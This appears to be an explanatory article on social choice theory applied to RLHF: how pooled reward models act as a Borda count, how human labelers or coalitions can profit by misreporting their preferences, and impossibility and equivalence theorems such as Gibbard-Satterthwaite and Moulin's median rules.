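# Group-strategyproof aggregation of human preferences in RLHF

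## How RLHF combines preferences, and what it means for a group to misreport

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model after its initial training on text. People called labelers compare pairs of responses, developers fit a scoring function to the comparisons, and further training pushes the model towards responses that score well. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude went through some version of this process. Labelers often disagree about what a good response is, and a labeler who expects the combined result to go against their view has a reason to answer falsely. Group-strategyproof aggregation combines the answers using a rule under which no group of labelers can benefit by answering falsely together. Most of the vocabulary comes from social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting.

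*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical company that builds an assistant for students applying to college. The company asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and would rather read something else, so training makes the assistant mention the grant less. The majority gains a little convenience, but the poorer students lose information they need to pay for college, and the comparisons don't record how much they care.

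### From comparisons to a trained model

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard pipeline. It begins with a labeler comparing two responses, y and y′, to a prompt x and marking the one she prefers. Over many labelers, this yields a win rate P(y ≻ y′), the probability that a randomly drawn labeler prefers y to y′.

Developers then fit a reward model, a function r that gives each response a single number. The usual link between rewards and win rates is the Bradley-Terry model:

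P(y ≻ y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a predicted win rate of 50%. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a predicted win rate of about 73%, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has about 95%. Fitting means choosing r to minimize the sum of log(1 + exp(−(r(winner) − r(loser)))) over all recorded comparisons. Each term is close to zero when the winner's reward is far above the loser's, and it grows steadily as the loser's reward rises above the winner's.

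The last stage trains the policy, which is the model seen as a rule π that gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses. Training looks for the policy that maximises

average reward − (1/β) · KL(π, π_base)

where π_base is the model before this stage and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The penalty keeps the new policy near the old one. If training finds the exact optimum, the result has a simple form:

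π(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y))

A large β means that training pushes hard towards high rewards, so even a small gap in reward can move a lot of probability. (Many papers put β in front of the KL term instead, and their β is the reciprocal of this one.)

### Why one pooled reward amounts to a Borda vote

These formulas don't record which labeler gave which answer. When labelers disagree, the fit settles the disagreement by the Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century.

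*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) uses an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, green second and blue last. The other three rank blue first, red second and green last. Each person compares each colour with its two rivals, so each colour is in ten comparisons, and its Borda score is the number it wins. Red has 7, blue 6 and green 2. The table also gives the best-fitting Bradley-Terry rewards, with red set to zero because only differences matter, and the resulting policy when the base model gives all three colours equal probability and β is 5. The right half shows the results if one of the three blue supporters reports blue, green, red instead of her true ranking.

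| Response | Wins (all honest) | Reward | Policy | Wins (one false ranking) | Reward | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 7 | 0 | 82.1% | 6 | 0 | 49.6% |
| Blue | 6 | −0.31 | 17.9% | 6 | 0 | 49.6% |
| Green | 2 | −1.55 | 0.04% | 3 | −0.85 | 0.7% |

With honest answers, red gets the highest reward, although three out of five labelers prefer blue to it. This happens because, in any best fit, a response's average predicted win rate must equal the average win rate that labelers gave it. The fitted rewards predict that red beats blue 58% of the time and green 82% of the time. The labelers' actual rates were 40% and 100%, but both pairs average 70%. Every response faces the same rivals if we count its comparison with itself as half a win. A response's predicted win rate against those rivals rises with its reward, so a response with more wins must get a higher reward.

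The blue supporter's false ranking exploits this. She already ranks blue first, so she cannot give it any more wins, but she can take a win away from red, its close rival, by ranking red last. This raises blue's probability from 18% to 50%. If she values blue at 1 and green at 0, she benefits as long as she values red at less than about 0.98. The incentive depends on how strongly training optimizes the learned reward. At β = 1, the same false ranking raises blue only from 38% to 41% and green from 11% to 18%, so she benefits only if she values red less than about a third as much as blue.

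Halpern and colleagues trace the averaging identity to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on calculating tournament results. Bradley and Terry found it again in 1952 and Lester Ford in 1957, in each case assuming that the win rates came from the Bradley-Terry formula. Anderson and co-authors stated the link to Borda in roughly its present form in 2009. Siththaranjan and colleagues then applied it to RLHF. They concluded from existing voting theory about Borda that labelers have an incentive to misreport, but they did not observe labelers doing it. Switching to another voting rule does not solve this problem in general, because of a theorem that Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s.

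The equivalence is exact only with unlimited comparisons and a reward for each response that the fit can set freely. Real reward models score all responses through shared parameters. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, adds that developers may oversample long or controversial responses, or send different pairs to different pools of labelers, and that either practice changes the effective score. The chapter also lists win rates that violate the Bradley-Terry model as a reason the equivalence fails. That seems too strict for freely fitted rewards, since no set of rewards reproduces the win rates in the colour example, yet the fitted ranking still matches Borda's.

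Many developers reduce each pair to its majority answer before fitting, and this choice in preparing the data matters more. According to Halpern and colleagues, the fit then ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win, which is the Copeland rule. In the colour example, that would put blue first.

### Utility as a weighted sum of features

To prove anything about misreporting one needs a model of what labelers want. Most of the proofs use a linear one, and Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give a full version of it. Each response has a list of d known numbers, its features φ(x, y). Labeler i has a private weight for each feature, collected in a vector θᵢ, and her utility from the response is the weighted sum:

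uᵢ(x, y) = θᵢ · φ(x, y)

If the features were brevity and caution, a labeler with weights 2 and −1 would value a response that scores 1 on brevity and 0.5 on caution at 1.5. Her utility from a policy is her average utility over prompts and the policy's responses to them. Because utility is linear in the features, only the policy's average features matter. We can therefore treat a policy as a point in d-dimensional space, which each labeler wants as far as possible in the direction of her own weights θᵢ. Social welfare is the average of the labelers' utilities, so it is highest when the point is as far as possible in the direction of their average weights.

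The model corresponds to a real design, in which developers fit one linear layer on top of a pretrained language model's internal representation. Halpern and colleagues regard it as a convenient special case, since in many systems training also changes the representation. The model also leaves out any labeler who cares about a quality that the features don't capture.

In the version by Kleine Buening and colleagues, each of k labelers receives a fixed set of n comparisons, and the training rule can use the identity of the labeler who gave each answer. Even honest answers are partly random, because a labeler with weights θᵢ picks each response with the Bradley-Terry probability. A labeler misreports by answering as someone with different weights would. Labelers cannot look at their random answers and then flip some of them, because that would be hard to distinguish from correcting their own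 noise. Labelers in this setup care only about the final policy, not the reward model used to produce it.

### Definitions

Let f be the training rule, which turns everyone's reports into a policy. Let t be the true preferences of the labeler or group in question, m a misreport, and o everyone else's reports. When answers are random, utility means expected utility.

A rule is **strategyproof** if, for every labeler i, every t, every m and every o,

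uᵢ(f(t, o)) ≥ uᵢ(f(m, o))

The condition covers every possible o, including reports that are themselves false. Honesty has to be a best reply to whatever the others do.

A rule is **approximately strategyproof**, or ε-strategyproof, if a lie can gain a labeler at most ε:

uᵢ(f(t, o)) ≥ uᵢ(f(m, o)) − ε

In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) review related work on auctions and voting rules fit by machine learning, where the largest gain from lying is called regret. They warn that searching for good lies can underestimate regret, because the search may miss the best one. This problem doesn't arise when ε comes from a proof.

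For groups there are two standards. A rule is **weakly group-strategyproof** if there is no coalition C, and no t, m and o, such that

uᵢ(f(m, o)) > uᵢ(f(t, o)) for every i in C

This is the form in *Single-Peaked Domain Augmented with Complete Indifference* (2026) and, for choices between two alternatives, in *The character of non-manipulable collective choices between two alternatives* (2022). A rule is **strongly group-strategyproof** if there is no coalition for which

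uᵢ(f(m, o)) ≥ uᵢ(f(t, o)) for every i in C, with > for at least one member

which is how *Breaking Ties among Equals* (2024) defines the term. The strong version implies the weak one. The weak one implies ordinary strategyproofness, since a coalition can have a single member.

The strong and weak definitions differ on whether a joint misreport counts as manipulation when some members of the group gain and others are merely no worse off. *Fair and Truthful Mechanisms for Dichotomous Valuations* (2020) gives an example from the division of goods in which one agent pretends to want only a single item and, as a result, another agent receives an extra item while the first loses nothing. This is a manipulation under the strong definition but not under the weak one, because the first agent gained nothing. *Equivalence between individual and group strategy-proofness under stability* (2023) defends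 the weak standard because a strict gain for every member gives each a clear reason to join. That standard is a sensible default for strangers on a labeling platform, but it is less convincing for friends, or where a small side payment can persuade an indifferent labeler to join. From here on, "group-strategyproof" without a qualifier means the weak version.

### Three sources of false answers

All these definitions concern people who want a different policy and would lie to get it. Two other kinds of bad data look similar in a dataset but need different remedies.

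The first comes from attackers who want to do damage. Researchers who study adversarial corruption usually assume that attackers control some fraction of the comparisons, and they analyze how much worse the trained policy can become. Kleine Buening and colleagues distinguish this work, which draws on robust statistics, from their own, which draws on mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules for self-interested participants. A strategyproof rule removes a labeler's incentive to lie about what she wants, but it doesn't protect against someone who wants a bad model and labels honestly. Conversely, even if the damage from corrupted comparisons is bounded, an ordinary labeler might still benefit from lying within that bound.

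Careless or empty answers are the other kind. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies six decades of survey research to labeling. People asked for an opinion they do not have tend to give one anyway, and they give a different one some months later. In two datasets of human feedback, PRISM and PluriHarms, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The results therefore depend heavily on which annotators are included, but they do not establish that the removed annotators had no views, because people who answer erratically may also hold different beliefs from the rest.

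Ghafouri and colleagues propose to detect such answers by testing whether a labeler stays consistent when the same question is repeated, reworded, or shown with the order swapped. A strategic labeler would probably pass, because someone who answers every question as if they had different weights is perfectly consistent, as is a coalition working from a shared script. The tests would also miss honest, careful labelers who disagree about whether "helpful" means informative or emotionally supportive.

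### Whether a coalition can hold together

Under either group definition, a coalition counts as a threat even if its members have no reason to trust each other, which matters a good deal in practice. Suppose two labelers agree that each will misreport on a matter she cares little about, as a favour to the other, and both would be better off if they kept the agreement. If the rule is strategyproof, each does at least as well by answering honestly, whatever the other does, so each is tempted to accept the favour and not return it.

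*Strategy-proof Budgeting via a VCG-like Mechanism* (2023) formalizes this argument for citizens who vote on a public budget. The mechanism charges each voter according to how her vote affects everyone else. Such mechanisms have a reputation for being vulnerable to groups, and voters can indeed gain from coordinated lies in this one. But the paper also proves, under some assumptions about preferences, that honesty is each voter's only best reply in every situation, so in any profitable conspiracy at least one member would do better by changing her report. It calls this property "One Step Coalition-Proof". *Immunity to Credible Deviations from the Truth* (Barberà, Berga and Moreno, 2017) builds the same idea into its definition by requiring a rule to resist only agreements that would be credible among the manipulators. This standard lies between individual and group strategyproofness. *Market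 tallies* (2026) similarly distinguishes deviations that merely benefit a coalition from those that are also self-enforcing.

Ordinary strategyproofness makes honesty a best reply, but not necessarily the only one. Under a rule based on medians, such as the median algorithm proposed for RLHF, a labeler's own report often doesn't change the outcome. She then gains nothing by breaking a promise to misreport, and the deal may well survive. Colluding labelers do, however, have trouble checking on each other. If a platform shows each labeler only her own tasks, and honest answers are partly random, she can learn little from the finished model about whether a partner kept her word.

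None of this helps when one party controls many accounts, because then there is nobody to break the deal. This is where the threat from coalitions is greatest, though what the party can gain depends on what it wants. If it acts for several people with different wishes, it can carry out the trades of favours that separate labelers could not trust each other to complete. If it has a single set of preferences across all its accounts, it cannot gain by lying under a strategyproof rule. Switching the accounts from lies to honest answers one at a time never leaves the party worse off, so honesty on all accounts is at least as good as any combination of lies. Under an ε-strategyproof rule, each switch can leave the party worse off by up to ε, so a party with c accounts may gain as much as c times ε by lying.

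Even an honest party gains from having more accounts, since they give it more weight. *Promoting Truthful Behaviour in Participatory-Sensing Mechanisms* (2015) studies a setting where participants report measurements, and treats each bloc as one player that controls a number of reports. With a median estimator, truth-telling is an equilibrium as long as no bloc controls a majority of the reports. A majority bloc can determine the estimate whatever the others report. *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* (2026) finds a similar limit in a scheme that scores sensors against their peers. Every partial coalition incurs a penalty for a shared bias, but the penalty shrinks as the coalition grows and disappears once one party controls all the sensors. The safeguard there is an identity check that stops one party from registering as the whole network.

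## Impossibility proofs: what manipulation-resistant training must give up

In the colour example, one false ranking raised the probability of a labeler's favourite response from 18% to 50%. No acceptable voting rule could replace Borda and prevent such manipulation. Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson conjectured this in 1961, and Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) independently proved it.

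### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers rules that take a ranking of responses from each person and return a single winner. Suppose people may hold any ranking, and at least three responses each win under some set of reported rankings. If the rule is strategyproof, it must be a dictatorship, which means the same person's favourite among the possible winners always wins.

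Salvador Barberà and Bezalel Peleg found a short proof, which is easiest to follow with two labelers, Ann and Bea, and no ties. For a given report from Ann, Bea's menu is the list of responses that Bea could make win by varying her own report.

1. Bea always gets her favourite response on her menu, since otherwise she would submit a different ranking. The same holds for Ann and her menu.
2. Ann's favourite possible winner, say red, is always on Bea's menu. Red wins under some pair of reports, so Bea has a report against which Ann can get red, and by step 1 an honest Ann does get it. It follows that a response which both rank first must win.
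3. Bea's menu depends only on Ann's first choice. Suppose two of Ann's possible rankings both start with red, but green is on Bea's menu only under the first. If Bea ranks green first and red second, Ann's first ranking produces green and her second produces red. An Ann who truly held the first ranking would lie.
4. When Ann ranks red first, Bea's menu contains either red alone or every possible winner. Suppose it contained red and blue but not green. Let Ann rank red, green, blue and let Bea rank green, blue, red. Blue wins. If Ann pretended to rank green first, green would win by step 2, and she prefers green to blue.
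5. Bea's menu is of the same type whatever Ann ranks first. Suppose it were red alone when Ann ranks red first, but everything when she ranks blue first. An Ann who ranks blue, red, green could then face a Bea who picks green, and would do better by pretending to rank red first.

Ann is the dictator if the menu always has one entry, and Bea is the dictator if it always has every entry. The argument extends to any number of people by induction.

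Steps 3 to 5 each use rankings under which someone would want to lie, so the proof requires that every ranking be possible. The theorem can fail if, for example, preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each labeler has an ideal point on a line and likes responses less as they get further from it in either direction. Step 4 also requires a third response, because majority voting is strategyproof when there are only two possible winners.

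Collecting ratings instead of rankings doesn't prevent manipulation. Gibbard's version of the impossibility theorem covers any procedure in which each person picks from a finite set of answers, including scores on a five-point scale. If three or more outcomes are possible and nobody is a dictator, somebody's best answer will sometimes depend on what the others do.

### Rules that use chance

A trained policy draws its responses at random, so a theorem about rules that pick a single winner doesn't establish the same limits for RLHF. Gibbard published a version for lotteries over ranked alternatives in 1977, and in 1978 he extended it to procedures that don't use rankings. With lotteries, a rule is strategyproof only if honesty maximises a labeler's expected utility for all utilities consistent with her ranking.

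Strategyproofness is a strong requirement. Suppose a labeler swaps two neighbours in her ranking, x and y. The swap can't change the total probability of the responses ranked above them. If it did, one of the two rankings would give that top group more probability, and a labeler who cared almost only about getting a response from that group would submit that ranking even if the other was her true one. The same reasoning applies at every cut-off except the one between x and y, so the swap can only move probability between those two responses.

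Now suppose a second labeler swaps a different pair. At least one of x and y is outside that pair, so the second swap doesn't change that one's probability, whichever way the first labeler ranks x and y. The second swap therefore doesn't change how much probability the first labeler's swap moves. That amount can depend only on the rest of the first labeler's ranking and on how the others order x and y.

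Gibbard showed that every strategyproof randomized rule is a mixture, with fixed probabilities, of **unilateral** rules, whose outcome depends on only one labeler's ranking, and **duple** rules, which give positive probability to at most two alternatives. *The Pareto Frontier for Random Mechanisms* (2015) states this result for strict preferences and three or more alternatives.

*Weighted Voting Via No-Regret Learning* (2017) gives two examples in this class that correspond to familiar voting rules. Randomized Borda, one of the randomized scoring rules, draws a response with probability proportional to its Borda score. Randomized Copeland draws two responses and holds a majority vote between them. The table applies both to the colour example, in which two labelers rank red > green > blue and three rank blue > red > green. It also includes random dictatorship, with each labeler equally likely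 to be chosen, and, for comparison, the standard RLHF policy at β = 5.

| Rule | Red | Blue | Green | Strategyproof? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | 82.1% | 17.9% | 0.04% | No |
| Randomized Borda | 46.7% | 40.0% | 13.3% | Yes |
| Randomized Copeland | 33.3% | 66.7% | 0% | Yes |
| Random dictatorship | 40.0% | 60.0% | 0% | Yes |

Randomized Borda uses the same win counts as standard RLHF. If a blue supporter falsely ranks red last, she moves one fifteenth of the probability from red to green without changing blue's share, which makes her worse off. The same lie helps her under standard RLHF because a large β magnifies small differences between the leaders.

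Randomized Borda picks green 13% of the time, even though all five labelers prefer red to green. Randomized Copeland avoids this here, but with hundreds of candidate responses, a random pair will often contain two poor ones. Neither rule is Pareto efficient, because each can pick a response when everyone prefers the same alternative. *Stronger Impossibility Results for Strategy-Proof Voting with i.i.d. Beliefs* (2015) gives the corollary that any strategyproof lottery rule that is Pareto efficient must be a random dictatorship.

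*Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from a condition that looks weaker, namely that a response everyone ranks first must win. It also allows the rule to return a set of alternatives, but a rule that meets both conditions always returns a set with one member.

If the randomly drawn labeler is indifferent between responses, a second randomly drawn labeler can break the tie, and so on. This method remains strategyproof and never picks a response that everyone would agree to replace. But a stricter kind of efficiency compares whole lotteries over responses, not just the responses they might produce. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (Brandl, 2015) shows that no extension of random dictatorship to preferences with ties can combine this kind of efficiency with even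 a much weaker form of strategyproofness.

Whether random dictatorship is the best strategyproof rule depends on the goal. In two worked examples, *The Pareto Frontier for Random Mechanisms* finds that mixtures of dictatorships are optimal for choosing alternatives that many people rank first, while majority votes between two alternatives are optimal for avoiding alternatives that many rank last.

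### Two training methods that one labeler can manipulate

Kleine Buening and colleagues extend these theorems to RLHF, starting with two existing methods that allow labelers to have different preferences. Pessimistic Social Welfare chooses the policy with the highest welfare under cautious estimates of each labeler's feature weights. MaxMin-RLHF chooses the policy that is best for the worst-off labeler. The examples omit the KL penalty and assume enough data to recover every reported weight exactly, so the caution in the first method has no effect.

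Response a has features (1/2, 1/2) and response b has features (3/4, 0). Labeler 1 has weights (1, 0), so she values a at 1/2 and b at 3/4. Labeler 2 has weights (0, 1) in the first example and (1/2, 1/2) in the second. In both examples, labeler 1 lies by reporting (1, −1), which exaggerates her preference for b over a by pretending she dislikes the second feature.

| Method | Labeler 1's report | Score of a | Score of b | Result |
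|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic Social Welfare (total) | Honest | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 3/4 + 0 = 3/4 | a |
| Pessimistic Social Welfare (total) | False | 0 + 1/2 = 1/2 | 3/4 + 0 = 3/4 | b |
| MaxMin-RLHF (minimum) | Honest | min(1/2, 1/2) = 1/2 | min(3/4, 3/8) = 3/8 | a |
| MaxMin-RLHF (minimum) | False | min(0, 1/2) = 0 | min(3/4, 3/8) = 3/8 | b |

Labeler 1 gains 1/4 each time. The MaxMin result assumes that the policy must pick one response. If it can mix them, the false report leads to response a with probability 3/7 and response b with probability 4/7, and labeler 1's utility rises from 0.50 to about 0.64, a smaller gain of about 0.14.

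Another example shows how much one strategic labeler can harm the others. There are eleven labelers and three features. Ten of the labelers put a weight of 0.1 on the first feature and care about nothing else. The eleventh puts a weight of 1 on the second feature. Nobody cares about the third, which could be whether the response is formatted as a list.

Response a scores 0.9999 on the first feature and zero on the others. Response b scores 0.01 on the second feature and 0.99995 on the third. The labelers' true utilities add up to 0.9999 for a and 0.01 for b, so Pessimistic Social Welfare picks a if everyone is honest. The eleventh labeler gets nothing from a, so she reports a weight of 1 on the third feature and zero on the rest. This raises b's reported total to 0.99995, just above a's, and the method picks b. She gains 0.01, and total welfare falls by 99%. Kleine Buening and colleagues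 prove that the loss can be made arbitrarily close to total by shrinking b's score on the second feature towards zero.

The example depends on one person's weight counting as much as ten other people's combined. Under the Bradley-Terry model, labelers with larger weights answer more consistently. The ten honest labelers choose the better of two responses only 52.5% of the time when the responses differ by one unit on the feature they care about. The liar follows the irrelevant feature 73% of the time. A developer could weaken this attack by rescaling every labeler's weights to the same length, but that wouldn't make the method strategyproof. In the first two-labeler example, the rescaled lie is about (0.71, −0.71), and b still wins by 0.53 to 0.50.

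### Why the guarantee falls to 1/k

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening et al., 2025) shows that no training rule that resists such lies can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable welfare, where k is the number of labelers. The full argument, in the paper's March 2025 preprint, turns any strategyproof training rule into a voting rule and then applies the theorems above.

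Take an election with k voters and m alternatives. The corresponding RLHF problem has one prompt, k labelers and m possible responses. Response number ℓ has a 1 as its ℓ-th feature and zeros elsewhere, so a labeler's weight on feature ℓ is simply her utility for that response. This lets the linear model express any ranking. The proof sets each labeler's utilities as follows, with δ a very small positive number:

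- 1 for her first choice
- 1 − δ for her second choice
- δ(m − j) for her j-th choice, from the third onwards

Everyone thus values two responses highly and the rest at almost nothing. (One text copy of the preprint shows −1 − δ for the second choice, probably because conversion software read a list dash as a minus sign. The argument needs 1 − δ, since a negative value would put the second choice last.)

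Suppose first that the training rule always settles on a single response. If it is strategyproof, so is the voting rule built from it. If the training rule also guarantees more than 1/k of the best welfare, it can't be a dictatorship. To see why, suppose labeler 1 is the dictator and ranks a₁ first and a₂ second, while everybody else ranks a₂ first and a₁ last. The dictator's choice, a₁, has an average utility of 1/k, while a₂ has an average of almost 1.

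The rule must also have at least three possible outcomes. When all labelers share one ranking, their third choice is nearly worthless, so a rule with a decent guarantee has to pick their first or second. Two possible outcomes are not enough when there are four or more responses, because some ranking places both below second. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem rules out such a voting rule, since it would be strategyproof and non-dictatorial with at least three possible outcomes.

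With ten labelers and δ = 0.01, the dictator's choice yields an average utility of 0.1 and the alternative yields 0.999. The preprint defines welfare as an average but adds up utilities here, which would give totals of 1 and 9.99 and the same ratio.

Random dictatorship does much better on these preferences. It draws someone who wants a₂ nine times out of ten, so average welfare is about 0.91. The proof therefore needs a harder case for rules that use chance. Suppose each of the ten labelers has a different favourite that is almost worthless to the other nine, and all ten rank the same compromise, b, second. Random dictatorship never picks b, so its average welfare is about 0.1, against almost 1 for b.

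A strategyproof rule could also hold votes between pairs, and one of those pairs might contain b, so the proof introduces K possible compromises. Pairwise votes can't give all of them much probability. At least one gets no more than 2/K, and the proof makes that one the labelers' shared second choice. With ten labelers and K = 400, the rule reaches at most about 10.5% of the best welfare. As K grows, this bound approaches 10%.

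This part of the proof has a gap because it treats the unilateral rules in Gibbard's mixture as dictatorships. Training could draw a labeler at random and then toss a coin between her top two choices. This rule is strategyproof but is not a mixture of dictatorships. In the ten-labeler example, it picks the compromise half the time, for an average welfare of about 0.55.

The bound seems to hold if the example changes slightly. Each labeler now has J − 1 private favourites that she values at about 1, and she ranks the compromise J-th at almost the same value. We can assume that a strategyproof unilateral rule treats all responses alike, because averaging it over every renaming of the responses achieves this without worsening its worst case. Such a rule can't give the compromise more probability than a response she ranks higher, because she would then swap the two in her report. The compromise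 therefore gets probability at most 1/J, which is negligible when J is large.

No stronger bound is possible when utilities are never negative, because random dictatorship with equal odds gives each labeler her favourite response with probability 1/k and so always achieves at least 1/k of the best welfare. In the worst case, then, no strategyproof training rule improves on picking one labeler at random and using her favourite response. The version published at NeurIPS 2025 keeps the result, which its abstract describes as a worst case where any strategyproof method does k times worse than the optimal policy.

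### Worst cases and ordinary data

The bound shows that every strategyproof rule does badly on some preferences, but not how common those preferences are. The hard example requires ten people who find one another's favourites nearly worthless but all like one compromise almost as much as their own favourites. If each labeler instead values the other nine favourites at 0.6, random dictatorship averages 0.64, and no policy could average more than 1. Labelers comparing two explanations of photosynthesis are probably more like this second group, but those comparing answers about abortion or religion may not be. Finding the usual loss requires measuring it on actual preference data.

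The comparison with optimal welfare also makes methods that labelers can manipulate look better than they are. Pessimistic Social Welfare finds the optimum in these examples if every labeler is honest, but the eleven-labeler case shows that one dishonest labeler may leave little of that welfare. A developer choosing between methods would want to compare the welfare each produces after labelers respond to its incentives.

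*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* argues that differences between voting and RLHF prevent well-known voting theorems from applying directly. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this problem by constructing an RLHF problem that behaves like an election, with a separate feature for every response. Real responses share features, which limits the rankings that labelers with linear utilities can have. For example, if one response's features lie exactly halfway between those of two others, no such labeler can strictly prefer it to both. The bound also assumes exact strategyproofness. Kleine Buening and colleagues also propose a median-based algorithm that allows small gains from lying and, under extra assumptions about the available policies and data, approaches the best welfare as the numbers of labelers and samples increase.

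### What protection against groups adds

When any ranking is possible and at least three responses can win, the only strategyproof rules that return a single winner are dictatorships, and these are also group-strategyproof. Requiring resistance to coalitions therefore excludes no further rules. A coalition without the dictator can't change the result, and one that includes her can't make every member better off because she already gets her favourite. If nobody is indifferent between responses, dictatorships also meet the strong version of group-strategyproofness, under which no coalition can help some of its members without hurting others. But if the dictator has two equal favourites, someone who prefers the one she didn't name could gain by persuading her to switch, and the rule would fail the strong version.

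With lotteries, however, a rule can be strategyproof without being group-strategyproof, and random dictatorship is an example. Suppose that two of the ten labelers from the earlier example, who have private favourites and a shared compromise, agree to name the compromise as their first choice. It now wins with probability 2/10, so each of them expects about 0.2 instead of 0.1. If all ten join in, the compromise is certain to win and everyone expects almost 1, so the manipulation raises welfare about tenfold. Any member would still do slightly better by naming her own favourite, but her gain is only δ/10, which may be too small to tempt her.

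The same deal works whenever two labelers both have some chance of being drawn, even if their odds differ. The only strategyproof and Pareto-efficient lotteries are random dictatorships, so group-strategyproofness leaves only the rule that always follows the same labeler. If each labeler values her favourite option at 1 and no option below 0, this rule guarantees 1/k of the best welfare, so its worst case is no worse than random dictatorship's. The loss appears in easier cases, such as when nine out of ten labelers agree. Random dictatorship then achieves about 91% of the best welfare, while a fixed dictatorship achieves about 10% if the dictator is the dissenter.

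Restricting the preferences that labelers may hold can also separate strategyproofness from group-strategyproofness, because it can allow strategyproof rules that aren't dictatorships. Some of those rules resist coalitions without further conditions, while others can be manipulated by two or three labelers acting together.

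## Theorems on when resisting individuals also means resisting groups

Suppose five labelers have single-peaked preferences about how long an answer should be, with ideal lengths of 100, 150, 200, 400 and 500 words. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply to such preferences, and a developer can use the median, 200 words.

### Why no coalition can profit from moving a median

The labelers who want 400 and 500 words already report numbers above the median, so exaggerating has no effect. They need help from someone whose ideal is 200 words or less, and she would lose by giving it. The general argument, for an odd number of labelers with honest median m, has three steps:

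1. More than half of the honest reports are at or below m.
2. If everyone in the coalition has an ideal above m, those reports all come from outsiders and don't change, so the median can't rise.
3. A coalition that raises the median must therefore include someone whose ideal is at or below m, and she preferred m to the new outcome.

The same argument in reverse applies to coalitions that lower the median. Since at least one member is always strictly worse off, the median satisfies even the strong version of group-strategyproofness.

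Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 how far this extends. As Barberà (2008), in *Group strategy-proof social choice functions*, states the theorem, an anonymous rule for single-peaked preferences is strategyproof exactly when it takes the median of the n reported ideals together with n + 1 fixed points, known as phantom voters. (An anonymous rule ignores who submitted which report.) With five labelers there are six phantoms, and their positions determine the rule:

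- Three at each end of the scale give the ordinary median.
- Five at the bottom and one at the top give the shortest length that anyone wants.
- Two at the bottom, two at 200 words and two at the top keep the answer at 200 words unless at least four labelers want it shorter or at least four want it longer.

Phantoms are outsiders whose reports never change, so the three steps above also apply to them. Every rule in Moulin's family is therefore group-strategyproof, and in one dimension, any anonymous strategyproof rule a developer chooses also resists manipulation by coalitions.

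### A condition under which the two properties coincide

*Individual versus group strategy-proofness* (Salvador Barberà, Dolors Berga and Bernardo Moreno, 2010) identifies other preferences for which resisting individuals also means resisting groups. Its condition, sequential inclusion, is easiest to state when no labeler ranks two responses equally. For any two responses y and z, the condition concerns only the labelers who prefer y to z. Labeler i comes before labeler j if j prefers y to everything that i likes no better than z. Sequential inclusion holds if, for every y and z, this relation can compare any two of these labelers and has no cycles.

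To see why this is enough, suppose a coalition could replace the honest outcome z with y, which every member prefers. The members switch from honest to false reports one at a time, starting with someone who comes before all the others. Because the rule is strategyproof, her switch produces an outcome she likes no better than z, and by the condition everyone else in the coalition likes that outcome less than y. We choose who switches next by applying the condition to y and the new outcome, and repeat this until only one member is left. She likes the current outcome less than y, and her own switch can't get her anything better than the current outcome, so it can't produce y.

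Single-peaked preferences satisfy the condition, as do single-dipped ones, where each person has a worst point and likes outcomes more as they get further from it. Separable preferences, where someone's view of one feature doesn't depend on the others, can violate it. In Barberà's example, two members of a club vote on whether to admit candidates a and b, and one vote is enough to admit a candidate. One member wants only a, the other wants only b, and both would rather admit nobody than admit both. Honest voting admits both candidates. Neither member could gain by lying alone, but both gain if neither votes for anyone, because the club then admits nobody.

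This matters for RLHF because linear utilities are separable. One member of a pair could value a at 1 and b at −2, while the other values a at −2 and b at 1. A linear model of labelers therefore allows rules that no individual can manipulate but that a pair can manipulate by trading votes.

The club has four possible outcomes, the fewest such an example can have, because when at most three outcomes can win, every strategyproof rule is group-strategyproof whatever preferences people have. *On the relation between Preference Reversal and Strategy-Proofness* (2021) reaches the same result in a different way. Barberà also shows that if a rule has k possible outcomes and depends only on how people rank those k, resisting coalitions of up to k − 2 people implies resisting all coalitions. A developer who lets labelers vote on four finished models would only have to rule out manipulation by individuals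 and pairs. These results assume that the rule returns a single winner, so they don't apply to a vote over all the probability distributions that a policy could have.

Sequential inclusion is sufficient but not necessary for individual and group strategy-proofness to coincide. It fails when people may hold any ranking of four or more responses, yet the two properties still coincide because of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. Barberà's partial converse is that if the properties coincide for a set of preferences and for every smaller set within it, sequential inclusion must hold. Le Breton and Zaporozhets (2007), in *On the Equivalence of Coalitional and Individual Strategy-Proofness Properties*, give another sufficient condition and apply it to dividing a fixed budget among several public goods. According to Barberà, their condition requires the set of possible preferences to be large enough,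 so unlike sequential inclusion, it can fail when a developer learns more about what labelers want and narrows the set.

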